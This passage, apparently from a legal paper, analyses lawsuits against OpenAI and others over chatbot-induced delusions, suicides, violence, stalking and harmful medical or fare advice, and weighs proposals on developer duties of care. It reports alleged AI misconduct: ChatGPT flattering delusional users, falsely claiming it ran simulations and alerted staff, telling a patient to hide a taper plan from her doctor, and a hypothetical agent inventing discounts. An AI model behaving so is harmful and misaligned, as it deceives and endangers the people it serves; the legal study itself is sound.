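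In the negligent design claim, the lawyers assert that OpenAI owed all foreseeable users a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. California law imposes a similar duty for physical injury, but in *Potter* the court rejected such a general duty for distress. The rule against negligence claims for purely financial loss is an obstacle to recovering for the damage to Brooks's career and finances. But as OpenAI's paying customer, he is closer to the exceptions to that rule than the businesses near the gas leak were.

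The claim for negligent failure to warn depends on the same duty. Brooks's lawyers support the claim with evidence of what OpenAI knew, including its admission about sycophancy. This evidence makes it easier to show that the harm was foreseeable, but California courts have not treated foreseeability alone as enough to establish that duty since *Thing*.

The Unfair Competition Law claim has the best chance of surviving, though it would bring Brooks the least money. The statute requires a loss of money or property, and Brooks bought a subscription after ChatGPT urged him to upgrade. The statute allows refunds and court orders but not damages for a ruined reputation. A court order could cost OpenAI far more than the refund. Brooks wants the court to require warnings about dependency, quarterly audits by an independent monitor, and the deletion of models built from conversations that OpenAI obtained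 without proper safeguards. A claim over a small subscription fee could therefore affect a developer's conduct in ways that the simple model of expected damages leaves out.

Brooks's lawyers also have to get past OpenAI's terms of use, which require arbitration and limit its liability to $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. They argue that the terms are unconscionable because the sign-up page mentions them only in faint text above a large "Continue" button. The limit matters a great deal for non-physical harm. In the invented example of harm B, 1,000 people each suffer $20,000 of distress. If none had paid more than $100 and a court enforced the limit, the developer would owe at most $100,000, a tenth of the cost of prevention, even if all of them sued and won.

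The complaint refers to "intentional torts" but does not plead any. A claim for intentionally or recklessly inflicting distress would avoid the problem of duty, and the lawyers do accuse OpenAI of consciously disregarding users' safety when they ask for punitive damages. They may have left out the distress claim because the same two law firms filed Garcia's suit in Florida, where it was the only claim Judge Conway dismissed.

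### Claimants who went to hospital

Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin, sued on the same day as Brooks. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc*, he alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he had discovered a way to travel faster than light. He sent it 1,460 messages in 48 hours. Between May and August 2025 he spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals, and a psychiatrist diagnosed "Brief Psychotic Disorder, likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions." He also lost his home. Irwin describes episodes in which he physically endangered himself and his family, so he has a better argument than Brooks that ChatGPT created a risk of bodily injury.

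Irwin's mother wrote to OpenAI in July 2025, the day after the *Wall Street Journal* article, asking for help with the cost of his treatment. She says the company negotiated for six weeks and was interested only in studying her son to improve its models. If she is right, OpenAI was trying to learn about this harm more than three months before he sued. That counts a little against the idea that developers investigate only what they can be sued for, although her letter blamed the company for his illness and so gave it some warning of a suit.

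Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, has the clearest physical injury. Tech Justice Law's 2026 complaint, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, alleges that GPT-4o encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ and, in March 2025, his attempt to kill himself. He could not breathe unaided when he reached hospital, and stayed almost two weeks before moving to a rehabilitation facility. California's ordinary presumption of a duty of care should cover these injuries, so the dispute will probably be about causation. Lines was diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2024 and had a manic episode on a flight in February 2025, before most of the exchanges he complains about. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* summarises his claim as being that ChatGPT drove him "deeper into those delusions", which means it made an illness worse rather than started one.

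| | Brooks | Irwin | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric history | None | None | Bipolar disorder |
| Hospital care | None alleged | 63 days, psychiatric | Almost two weeks, then rehabilitation |
| Physical harm | Missed meals | Lost sleep; episodes of physical danger | Near-fatal suicide attempt |
| Financial loss | Career, finances, subscription | Home, career, subscription | Medical expenses |
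| Wording of the damages claim | "Financial, reputational, and emotional" | Much the same as Brooks | "Injuries and losses", including pain and suffering |

Lines makes claims that Brooks does not. One is that OpenAI broke California's rules on medical licensing, including a law against AI systems that imply they are licensed professionals. Lines's own lawyers say that law took effect around January 2026, which was long after his injury. They also cite a California statute that stops a developer from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. That statute removes a defence, but it would not give Brooks the duty of care he lacks.

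On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced suits by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, two of the five private complaints that Bernard and Hendrix counted that week. Hill had wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information. Both say that months of conversation with ChatGPT caused "AI-induced psychosis", from which they are recovering. That phrase is not an established diagnosis, unlike Irwin's brief psychotic disorder, and Irwin's medical records may help his case more than a label chosen by his lawyers would.

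### Twelve suits before one judge

The Raine case is part of a coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5431. According to the Superior Court of California's file in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the claimants asked to coordinate eight suits, and Judge Stephen Murphy added four more when he granted the request on 3 February. Five of the original eight are wrongful death cases. Brooks, Irwin and Hannah Madden, a 32-year-old who alleges delusions and suicidal thoughts, brought the other three. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines opposed it.

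Murphy's order decided where the cases would be heard but did not rule on their merits. It halted "further proceedings on pleading challenges", in which OpenAI could argue that Brooks has no claim even if everything he alleges is true. The coordination trial judge will therefore consider whether OpenAI owed Brooks a duty, while also handling cases in which someone died.

Coordination makes a claim like Brooks's cheaper to pursue. The claimants' lawyers expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. A claimant would be unlikely to pay for all that alone to recover an uncertain sum for distress, but might if grieving families shared the cost. A settlement covering the whole group could also pay Brooks something even if he would have lost alone. But coordinated cases need not go to trial together, and the judge can deal separately with those that raise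 different issues.

### How the lawyers describe the injuries

In the paragraphs where they ask for damages, Brooks and Irwin both claim "financial, reputational, and emotional injuries". Neither recasts his distress as physical injury there, though both would be expected to if claimants do this. Irwin's lawyers used the same words in his product claims even though he had spent two months in hospital.

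This is weaker evidence against the prediction than it seems, because the lawyers were working from a template. Parts of Brooks's complaint refer to "her" lost job and apartment, and the final request for damages calls him "Allan Madden". The lawyers probably copied these passages from Madden's complaint, which they filed the same day. The damages wording may reflect haste more than strategy, and the passages about the job and apartment are not reliable evidence of what Brooks lost.

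Elsewhere the lawyers do emphasise physical harm. In their request for coordination, they called the suits by Brooks, Irwin and Madden "personal injury" actions and told the Superior Court of California that all eight cases involved "serious physical and mental health injuries". Their summary lists wrongful death among the claims of Madden, who is alive. Brooks's complaint links chatbot delusions to lost sleep, reduced appetite and rapid weight loss, and includes several paragraphs on dopamine and the brain regions it affects. Judging by their titles, the studies cited there mostly concern schizophrenia and people at risk of psychosis rather than chatbot users. By October 2026, Tech Justice Law was saying that ChatGPT had caused users "physical and emotional harm".

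The prediction is therefore partly right. Lawyers add bodily detail where they can, but they have not hidden that Brooks's losses are emotional and financial. The prediction would be entirely wrong only if claimants like him also did as well as those with physical injuries.

Lawyers may influence the mix of cases more through which clients they take than through how they word the complaints. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Brooks's lawyers convert to 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, and most presumably never think of suing. People in distress must vastly outnumber those who die, yet deaths outnumbered surviving claimants by five to three in the request for coordination. A developer that learned about harm only from lawsuits would badly misjudge how often each kind occurs.

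### Ramakrishnan's proposed duty

Ramakrishnan rejects a general duty on developers to avoid causing severe distress, although his example of a child distressed by sexualised conversation might seem to call for one. He thinks such a duty would be too broad, since it could make a developer liable for withdrawing a model that users had become attached to.

Under his alternative, developers would have to take reasonable care not to release models that behave in ways that would be an intentional tort or a crime if a comparable person did the same, such as fraud or outrageous conduct that causes severe distress. The developer would still be liable only if it had been careless.

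Ramakrishnan gives several reasons for this duty. Many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour. He concedes that victims could rarely show that they relied on those promises, but argues that governments did when they held back from regulating. Courts have also created new torts before, including those for invasion of privacy, when the law fell behind common moral views. Users may depend on the developer's care in ways they cannot check. The developer is also more closely involved in the wrong than a programming teacher whose pupil later commits fraud, because it made the model. The nearest precedent he offers is a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee responsible, even though the loss was purely financial.

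Ramakrishnan rejects the simpler idea of making developers answer for their models as employers answer for their staff, because he thinks it focuses on the wrong question. He imagines a user who shows signs of being suicidal to one model and, a week later, gets a dangerous answer from another model on the same site. The second model had no record of the earlier conversation and may have behaved reasonably, so the question is whether the developer should have connected the two conversations.

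Brooks's case is a hard test for the proposed duty, because flattery is not a tort. A friend who sincerely believed in chronoarithmics and praised it for three weeks would have done nothing unlawful, however bad the results. Fraud requires a false statement by someone who knows it is false or does not care whether it is true, and Ramakrishnan would also require that the victim reasonably relied on it. Most of ChatGPT's praise does not meet these requirements. Whether a language model can be sincere is an open question, but a court comparing ChatGPT with a person would find enthusiastic bad judgement more often than deceit.

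Some statements come closer, such as ChatGPT's claim that it had run successful simulations. A person who reported tests they had never run would be lying, and Brooks relied on such results when he contacted security agencies. OpenAI would reply that his reliance was unreasonable because both he and his brother had doubts. ChatGPT's claim that it had alerted OpenAI's staff was plainly false, but it came after Brooks had stopped believing in the theory, so it caused little of his loss.

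Outrageous conduct may be a better fit. ChatGPT mentioned in its messages that Brooks was barely sleeping and that his brother was worried. A person who knew this and kept telling him he was not delusional might well be acting with reckless disregard for his health. On this reading, the wrong is continuing to agree after clear warning signs, so the first days of flattery would not count. Developers would then have a reason to detect users in crisis and to stop models from inventing test results. They would have much less reason to reduce everyday sycophancy, even if it leads some users into a crisis.

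### Letting a jury infer carelessness

Ramakrishnan also proposes making breach of duty easier to prove. Claimants usually need experts to explain what a careful developer would have done, and many qualified experts have worked for the leading AI companies, own shares in them or need access to their models. He suggests that if a model has clearly malfunctioned, a jury should be allowed to find the developer careless without further evidence of carelessness. Many states already have a similar rule for products, and negligence law has long let juries infer fault from accidents that do not ordinarily happen without it.

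Ramakrishnan suggests defining a malfunction either as behaviour that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it or as behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. The second definition would help Brooks more, because he asked directly whether he was delusional, and a user who asks that can reasonably expect not to get false reassurance. One of Ramakrishnan's examples of a malfunction is a model that endorses the plainly false beliefs of an evidently psychotic user. OpenAI could answer that Brooks was not evidently psychotic, since he had no diagnosis and was talking about mathematics.

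The malfunction rule would not create a duty of care to Brooks, so without the proposed duty it would not help his negligence claims. Lines could use the rule immediately, because his physical injuries already bring him within the ordinary duty. If courts adopted only the malfunction rule, they would widen the gap between developers' incentives to prevent physical harm and their incentives to prevent distress. For example, if the rule raised the chance of a successful claim by half for a death like harm A but left it unchanged for distress like harm B, the developer's saving from preventing A would rise from $3m to $4.5m, while its saving from preventing B would stay at $20,000.

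## Violence against people who never used the chatbot

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT, which allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him and trying to kill him. Adams's estate avoids Allan Brooks's main problem because she suffered physical harm, which tort law protects against most broadly. If she never accepted OpenAI's terms of use, the arbitration clause and the $100 limit should not bind her estate. But OpenAI can argue that Soelberg, rather than ChatGPT, caused her death, and that the company had no duty to protect a stranger from one of its users.

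### The Soelberg ruling

The bank serving as executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in a California state court in December 2025. About three weeks later, Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Her suit describes Soelberg, the killer, as another victim of ChatGPT and makes the same legal claims as the bank's.

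OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because the state case dealt with the same issues. He refused on 13 April 2026. Federal courts may give way to a parallel state case only in exceptional circumstances, and Seeborg doubted that the state case would settle everything in the federal one. He did not decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty of care, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused either death.

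According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, Seeborg treated whether ChatGPT encouraged violence against others as a separate question from whether it encouraged self-harm. He added that a failure-to-warn claim depends on what OpenAI knew, or should have known, about each risk. The evidence the Raines and others have collected that OpenAI knew about suicidal users may therefore not help Adams's estate much.

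### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

Some claimants allege that ChatGPT itself contributed to the violence. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes one such suit, which alleges that the chatbot wrote a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband. Other claimants say that OpenAI knew a user was dangerous and told nobody. That second accusation conflicts with an old rule that people generally have no duty to control someone else's behaviour or to warn others about it.

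The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians asked campus police to detain him. The police let him go after he promised to stay away from her, and he later killed her. The court held that therapists who conclude, or should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect reasonably identifiable victims.

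California turned the rule into a statute in 1985. Under the current version, therapists meet their duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect and 17 that only permit it.

A developer resembles a therapist in some respects. Users tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and the company can cut off their access. Lior argues that a duty to warn might suit developers better than therapists, because a therapist who warns a victim must break a strong duty of confidentiality, while a general-purpose chatbot company probably owes its users a weaker one. But the therapist's duty rests on a close relationship with one patient, and OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. Even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and Lior doubts that developers or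 their moderators have the expertise. Many users who talk about violence don't name a target, whereas Poddar's therapist knew whom Poddar was threatening.

Lior would start with a narrow duty that covers conversations automated systems have already flagged as dangerous. The comparison with a therapist is most convincing once an employee has read the conversation and judged the user's intentions.

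### What OpenAI knew before two shootings

A gunman who had allegedly consulted ChatGPT carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's suit over the attack, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow of a man who died in the attack has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

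That reply deals with free speech and leaves duty open. She may be able to use the Florida rule on foreseeable risks that Judge Conway applied in Garcia. Under that rule, she might not have to prove that OpenAI knew about this gunman, although other judges may treat a stranger's crime differently from a user's suicide.

OpenAI knew much more about Jesse Van Rootselaar. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and a teacher at a school, and finally herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canadian ministers that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning".

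Some employees apparently disagreed. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, the law firm that represents the victims, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to call the police. Seven families sued OpenAI in the United States in April, and 30 people who had been at the school sued in September. The September suits allege that the company's public relations and policy team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled its safety investigators. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision. Kwon's published denial concerns who made the decision and why, but does not address whether investigators recommended a report.

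Van Rootselaar later opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. O'Leary wrote that the company had a system for catching banned users who return. According to Futurism, the claimants say there was no such system to evade, because OpenAI told banned users how to open new accounts.

OpenAI has asked the California federal court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits so that courts in British Columbia can hear them, arguing that the province's interest in the case "far outweighs" California's (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia has weakened that argument by itself suing OpenAI in California (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

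The two shootings illustrate a problem with basing a duty on what a developer knows. OpenAI can say that it knew nothing of the Florida gunman's plans, but it had looked at Van Rootselaar's account. A developer's own monitoring can therefore supply claimants with evidence, as in the Raine case. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father suing over his son's suicide alleges that Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks and that the company did not restrict it. Lior worries that a broad duty would encourage companies to stop monitoring, although she expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defence.

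### A stalking victim's court order

The case whose facts best fit *Tarasoff* involved no physical injury. The plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her ex-boyfriend's delusions and wrote clinical-looking reports that portrayed her as abusive and dangerous. He sent them to her family, friends and clients, and eventually threatened to kill her. In August 2025 OpenAI's system deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. An employee restored it the next day, even though his chat logs allegedly named people he was targeting. Doe reported him to OpenAI in November. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, did nothing more. Police arrested him in January 2026.

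Unlike most victims of chatbot users, Doe was therefore an identifiable target, and the company had received a direct warning. One of her claims is negligent entrustment, the theory used against someone who lends a car to a drunk driver. But she is suing over fear, panic attacks, harassment and damage to her reputation. *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, expresses scepticism about most of her claims because they appear to involve pure emotional distress. Her position is still better than Brooks's because death threats involve a danger of physical injury.

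Doe sued on 9 April 2026, and on 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked until 6 May and to give her lawyers his chat logs. OpenAI had already suspended the account on 8 April, when it says it first learned of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That claim seems to conflict with the report Doe says she made in November.

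Judges deciding whether to grant temporary orders consider the claimant's chance of winning and the harm each side could suffer in the meantime. Keeping one suspended account closed would do OpenAI almost no harm, while reopening it could put Doe in danger. She could therefore obtain protection without first showing that she was likely to win much in damages. For victims of distress, an order to act may be more useful than a claim for compensation, particularly when the harm is continuing.

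Such orders can do only a limited amount to change developers' behaviour. Someone has to know about the danger and go to court, which the children in Tumbler Ridge could not have done, and an order about one account does not change the product. Doe wants a permanent injunction that would, among other things, stop ChatGPT from producing psychological analyses of identifiable people and require OpenAI to act on reports of stalking. She would have to win on a legal claim to get it, and the restrictions on what ChatGPT may write would face free-speech objections.

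### Whether governments or lawsuits changed the police policy

OpenAI was already referring some users to the police before Tumbler Ridge. In 2025 it confirmed that staff reviewed threats of serious harm to others and could report extreme cases, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. MobileSyrup (2026) reported that, after the shooting, the company defended its decision about Van Rootselaar partly by warning that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade privacy. Canadian ministers met company representatives on 24 February, and O'Leary's letter followed two days later.

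O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now report the June 2025 account. The company's criteria now allow for dangerous users who don't discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. At the ministers' request, OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police. It also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, and to review the thresholds at which its systems flag possible violence.

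| Date | OpenAI's action | Nearby pressure |
|---|---|---|
| "Several months" before February 2026 | Consults experts on its criteria for police referrals | Suits over suicides; the Soelberg suits arrive in December 2025 |
| 26 February 2026 | Promises a police contact and better detection of banned users | Ministers' meeting two days earlier |
| 8 April 2026 | Suspends the account of Doe's ex-boyfriend | Doe sues the next day |
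| 28 April 2026 | Publishes a statement on violence and police referrals | Seven families sue the next day |

The February promises are the clearest response to governments. They came two months before the seven families sued, and in its letter OpenAI attributes the police contact to the ministers. MobileSyrup also links the company's tougher stance to threats of regulation. But OpenAI says it had begun revising its referral criteria months earlier, before the shooting. If so, Canadian pressure cannot have started that revision. It might have been a response to the suits over suicides or to Soelberg's killing of his mother, although OpenAI was writing to angry ministers and so also had reason to date its improvements early.

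Lawsuits are a more likely cause of the suspension of the ex-boyfriend's account. Doe's own report in November had not led to a ban, and OpenAI suspended the account the day before she sued. It is harder to tell what prompted the company's April statement, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). It appeared a few days after Sam Altman apologised to Tumbler Ridge, and OpenAI may also have known that the suits were coming. The statement's promise to notify police of "an imminent and credible risk" to others repeats wording that OpenAI had already used to defend its silence in 2025, so the main change seems to be in how staff apply the test.

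This history only modestly supports the idea that liability drives safety work. Governments prompted the most specific changes, but they acted because people had died. Officials can therefore push developers to focus on preventing physical harm even where tort law plays little part.

### Monitoring, reports and the people wrongly reported

Claims for failure to warn give developers a reason to scan conversations for signs of violence, employ people to review them, make bans last and report more users to the police. Identifying the right users is difficult because very few are planning an attack. Suppose, in another invented example, that 500 million people use a chatbot and 50 of them are planning an attack. A system that catches 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags one harmless user in 100,000 would flag about 5,000 harmless people. If reviewers cleared nine in ten of those and kept every real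 case, the company would still report about 500 harmless people to the police, along with the 45 who were planning attacks.

Those reports might well be worthwhile if the police could stop even a few attacks. But each time a developer lowered the threshold further, it would probably report more harmless users for each additional attacker it caught. People who are wrongly reported usually suffer fear, embarrassment and a loss of privacy, which tort law compensates much less reliably than a gunshot wound. Privacy or defamation law may help in some cases, and a police visit that turns violent could cause physical injury. Outside these cases, a developer worried about damages has more reason to fear missing an attacker than reporting a harmless user.

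In June 2025, however, OpenAI decided not to report Van Rootselaar's conversations to the police. It later cited privacy and distress to young people as reasons for restraint. The company appears to have given weight to harms that seldom lead to successful lawsuits. It also had a commercial reason not to report, because people may stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them, and no court had clearly required it to call the police.

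The rules for disclosure nonetheless prioritise physical injury. OpenAI (2026) tells government agencies that, without valid legal process, it will release user data only in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury. This wording closely follows an exception in the federal law on stored communications, so privacy law is a better explanation for it than fear of tort suits. A threshold like this does little for someone in Doe's position until harassment turns into threats of violence.

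Lior suggests companies could protect privacy by letting staff read conversations only if a classifier flags them. That would limit casual snooping, but software would still scan everyone's messages, and governments might press for access to what it found. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to leaving these decisions to companies that profit from the product and thinks they should be required to report violent threats. Such a requirement could make the threshold for reporting public, but a badly drafted one could increase the number of mistaken reports.

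Developers can also reduce the danger without reporting anyone. A chatbot that questioned a user's suspicions about his mother or former girlfriend, instead of elaborating on them, might have helped both Adams and Doe. Defective design claims give developers a reason to make that kind of change, whereas a duty to warn mainly gives them a reason to find dangerous users after the conversation has gone wrong.

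## False statements that cost money, health or reputation

A chatbot can also do harm by being wrong. It might tell a traveller that a refund is available when it isn't, tell a patient that a dangerous symptom is harmless, or tell a lender that an honest builder has a conviction for fraud. In each case the model makes the same technical error by stating something false with no sign of doubt. But the three people harmed suffer different losses and have very different claims in tort law. The traveller loses only money, the patient may die, and the builder, who may never have used a chatbot, loses his reputation.

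### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page the chatbot linked to ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket in each direction, applied for the discount the day before flying home, and spent months emailing the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not refund the difference.

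Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a claim for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada owed the duty because the two had a commercial relationship as service provider and consumer.

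Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He said the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and the tribunal's fee. By the decision's own figures, the damages were C$20 too low, because Rivers understated what Moffatt had paid by C$10 and overstated the discounted price of the outbound flight by C$10. Few people would pursue a claim for C$650, let alone return to a tribunal over C$20. Moffatt had no lawyer, and the tribunal charged only C$125, which Air Canada had to repay. A cheap tribunal makes claims over small losses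 more likely, but customers still have to notice the error, keep a screenshot and persist for months.

The decision does not bind other courts. In an email discussion among private-law scholars that included Daly (2024), Steve Hedley called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis of the problem. Another participant wondered what Air Canada's contract terms had been and whether they would have been enforceable against a consumer. Rivers did not have to decide that question, because the airline described its terms without producing them. A company that produced its terms might have won on that point.

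In February 2023, Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. If it did, one customer's complaint led to the correction about a year before the tribunal ordered any payment. The airline was well placed to correct the error because it concerned the airline's own refund policy.

### Bad advice from a general-purpose chatbot

Suppose instead that a ChatGPT subscriber asks about a tax deduction, gets a confident but wrong answer and has to pay a $5,000 penalty. The subscriber also has a commercial relationship with OpenAI, so Rivers's reasoning about duty might seem to apply.

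Reliance would be harder to prove than it was against Air Canada, which customers could reasonably expect to know its own fares. ChatGPT's answer was about the government's rules, the app displays a warning that it can make mistakes, and OpenAI instructs users in its terms not to use the output as a substitute for professional advice. American courts also tend to define negligent misrepresentation more narrowly than Rivers did. They usually ask whether the defendant supplied the information to guide the claimant, or a limited group that included the claimant, in a particular kind of transaction. The subscriber could argue that OpenAI sells guidance, and OpenAI could reply that it sells a general tool and knew nothing about this tax return. If a court accepted OpenAI's reply, the ordinary rule against negligence claims for purely financial loss would apply.

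Even a plaintiff who proved that the developer owed a duty might not recover much. Under the limit on liability that Allan Brooks is challenging, a subscriber who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 of the $5,000.

Companies that sell AI legal help also limit their liability by contract. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) cites six examples, including DoNotPay. Many providers describe what they offer as "legal information" or "self-help", even though their systems effectively give advice. Some are start-ups that serve thousands of people but have very little money. If a repeated error would cost more than such a company owns, the company has no financial reason to worry about the excess. This problem matters less for OpenAI or Google, which could pay.

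Amir and colleagues point out that people who ask a chatbot for legal advice because lawyers are too expensive would need legal help to sue its provider. These users may also lose money in court, where judges have penalised people without lawyers for filing arguments containing AI-generated errors they lacked the expertise to spot. The paper's proposed remedy is liability insurance that would compensate users through a fixed procedure and charge providers more when their systems perform badly.

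Developers may feel some of this pressure through their business customers. An airline that has to honour its chatbot's mistaken promises can demand better accuracy from the model's supplier or switch to another. A private user with a tax question has no comparable bargaining power. The same kind of error could therefore matter more to a developer in an airline's chatbot than in the developer's own app.

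### A model that commits fraud

In Moffatt's case the chatbot was misinformed. Ramakrishnan's example of a sales agent that defrauds a customer on its own initiative is more troubling. An airline's sales agent, for example, might invent discounts because it learned in training that they close sales.

A person who did this would be liable for fraud. The customer cannot sue the model, which is not a legal person, and neither the airline nor the developer had the state of mind that fraud requires. The airline might still have to compensate the customer, as Air Canada did. But the developer, which trained the agent carelessly, owes the customer no duty of care under existing doctrine because the customer has lost only money. If the airline has gone bankrupt, the customer may recover nothing.

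Ramakrishnan's proposed duty of care would cover this case, since the model did something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. It would not help the subscriber who paid a tax penalty, because an honest mistake about a deduction is neither a crime nor an intentional tort. Users would therefore still bear the cost of most bad financial and legal advice. That may be right for a free answer to a casual question, but it is harder to defend when a company advertises its chatbot as a source of expert help.

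### Advice that causes physical injury

The question of duty is much easier when the wrong answer concerns health. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI on 22 July 2026. According to ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a Reuters story, he alleges that GPT-4o advised him to limit his movement and stay at home when he described recurrent dizzy spells. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, it said this was probably not dangerous. The next day he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs caused by blood clots, and nearly died.

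Winters says his doctors thought his lack of movement had probably caused the clots. If a jury agrees, ChatGPT's advice contributed to the illness as well as to the delay in treating it. That would strengthen his case, because someone who blames a chatbot only for delay has to prove that earlier treatment would have helped.

On 27 October, the parents of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, over her death. She had taken the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine for several years. After learning that she would lose her job, she worried that problems with her memory and speech would make it hard to find another, and asked ChatGPT to help her reduce the dose. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) reports the family's allegations that ChatGPT drew up a schedule of about 25 days and later sped up the reductions. As she cut the dose,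 she had seizures and other symptoms. ChatGPT allegedly told her these were part of her recovery and at one point advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan.

Wan died on 12 February 2026. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also happen to people who are taking their medication. Her parents therefore have to show that reducing her medication contributed to her death, and the seizures she had during the reduction may help them. No court has yet tested their claim (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026).

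OpenAI has given a similar answer to each of these claims. After Winters sued, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. But both cases raise doubts about how much a general warning in the terms of use helps someone whose chatbot keeps answering as though it were in charge of the treatment. Winters alleges that early replies advised him to consult a professional and that later ones stopped doing so. Wan asked at least 158 questions about problems with the reduction, according to the logs of her conversations, and most of the replies did not send her to a doctor.

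Pusateri also argued that blaming chatbots for people's medical decisions oversimplifies a bigger problem and could keep useful tools from patients. The argument has some merit. People often ask ChatGPT about their health because they can't easily see a doctor, so refusing to answer any health questions would also do harm. But even rare errors matter when so many people ask. OpenAI said in January 2026 that 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about their health. If one in 100,000 of them received dangerous advice, that would be 400 people a day.

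Winters and Wan's parents both accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* and Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. States license lawyers too, so someone who received bad legal advice could try a similar argument. It would probably be less useful, because a claimant with a purely financial loss usually still has to establish a duty of care, even though breaking a safety statute can help to prove carelessness.

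The orders that claimants want could affect OpenAI more than damages would. Winters wants the court to make ChatGPT end conversations when a user needs immediate medical help. Winters also wants it to pause the rollout of ChatGPT Health, which gives advice based on users' medical records, until outsiders have audited its safety. A family that sued in May 2026 over a fatal accidental overdose also wants OpenAI to pause ChatGPT Health, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. OpenAI replied that the man had used an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. Withdrawing a model stops it from giving bad advice, but users still need to know whether its replacement is better.

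### Why people can sue over a false accusation

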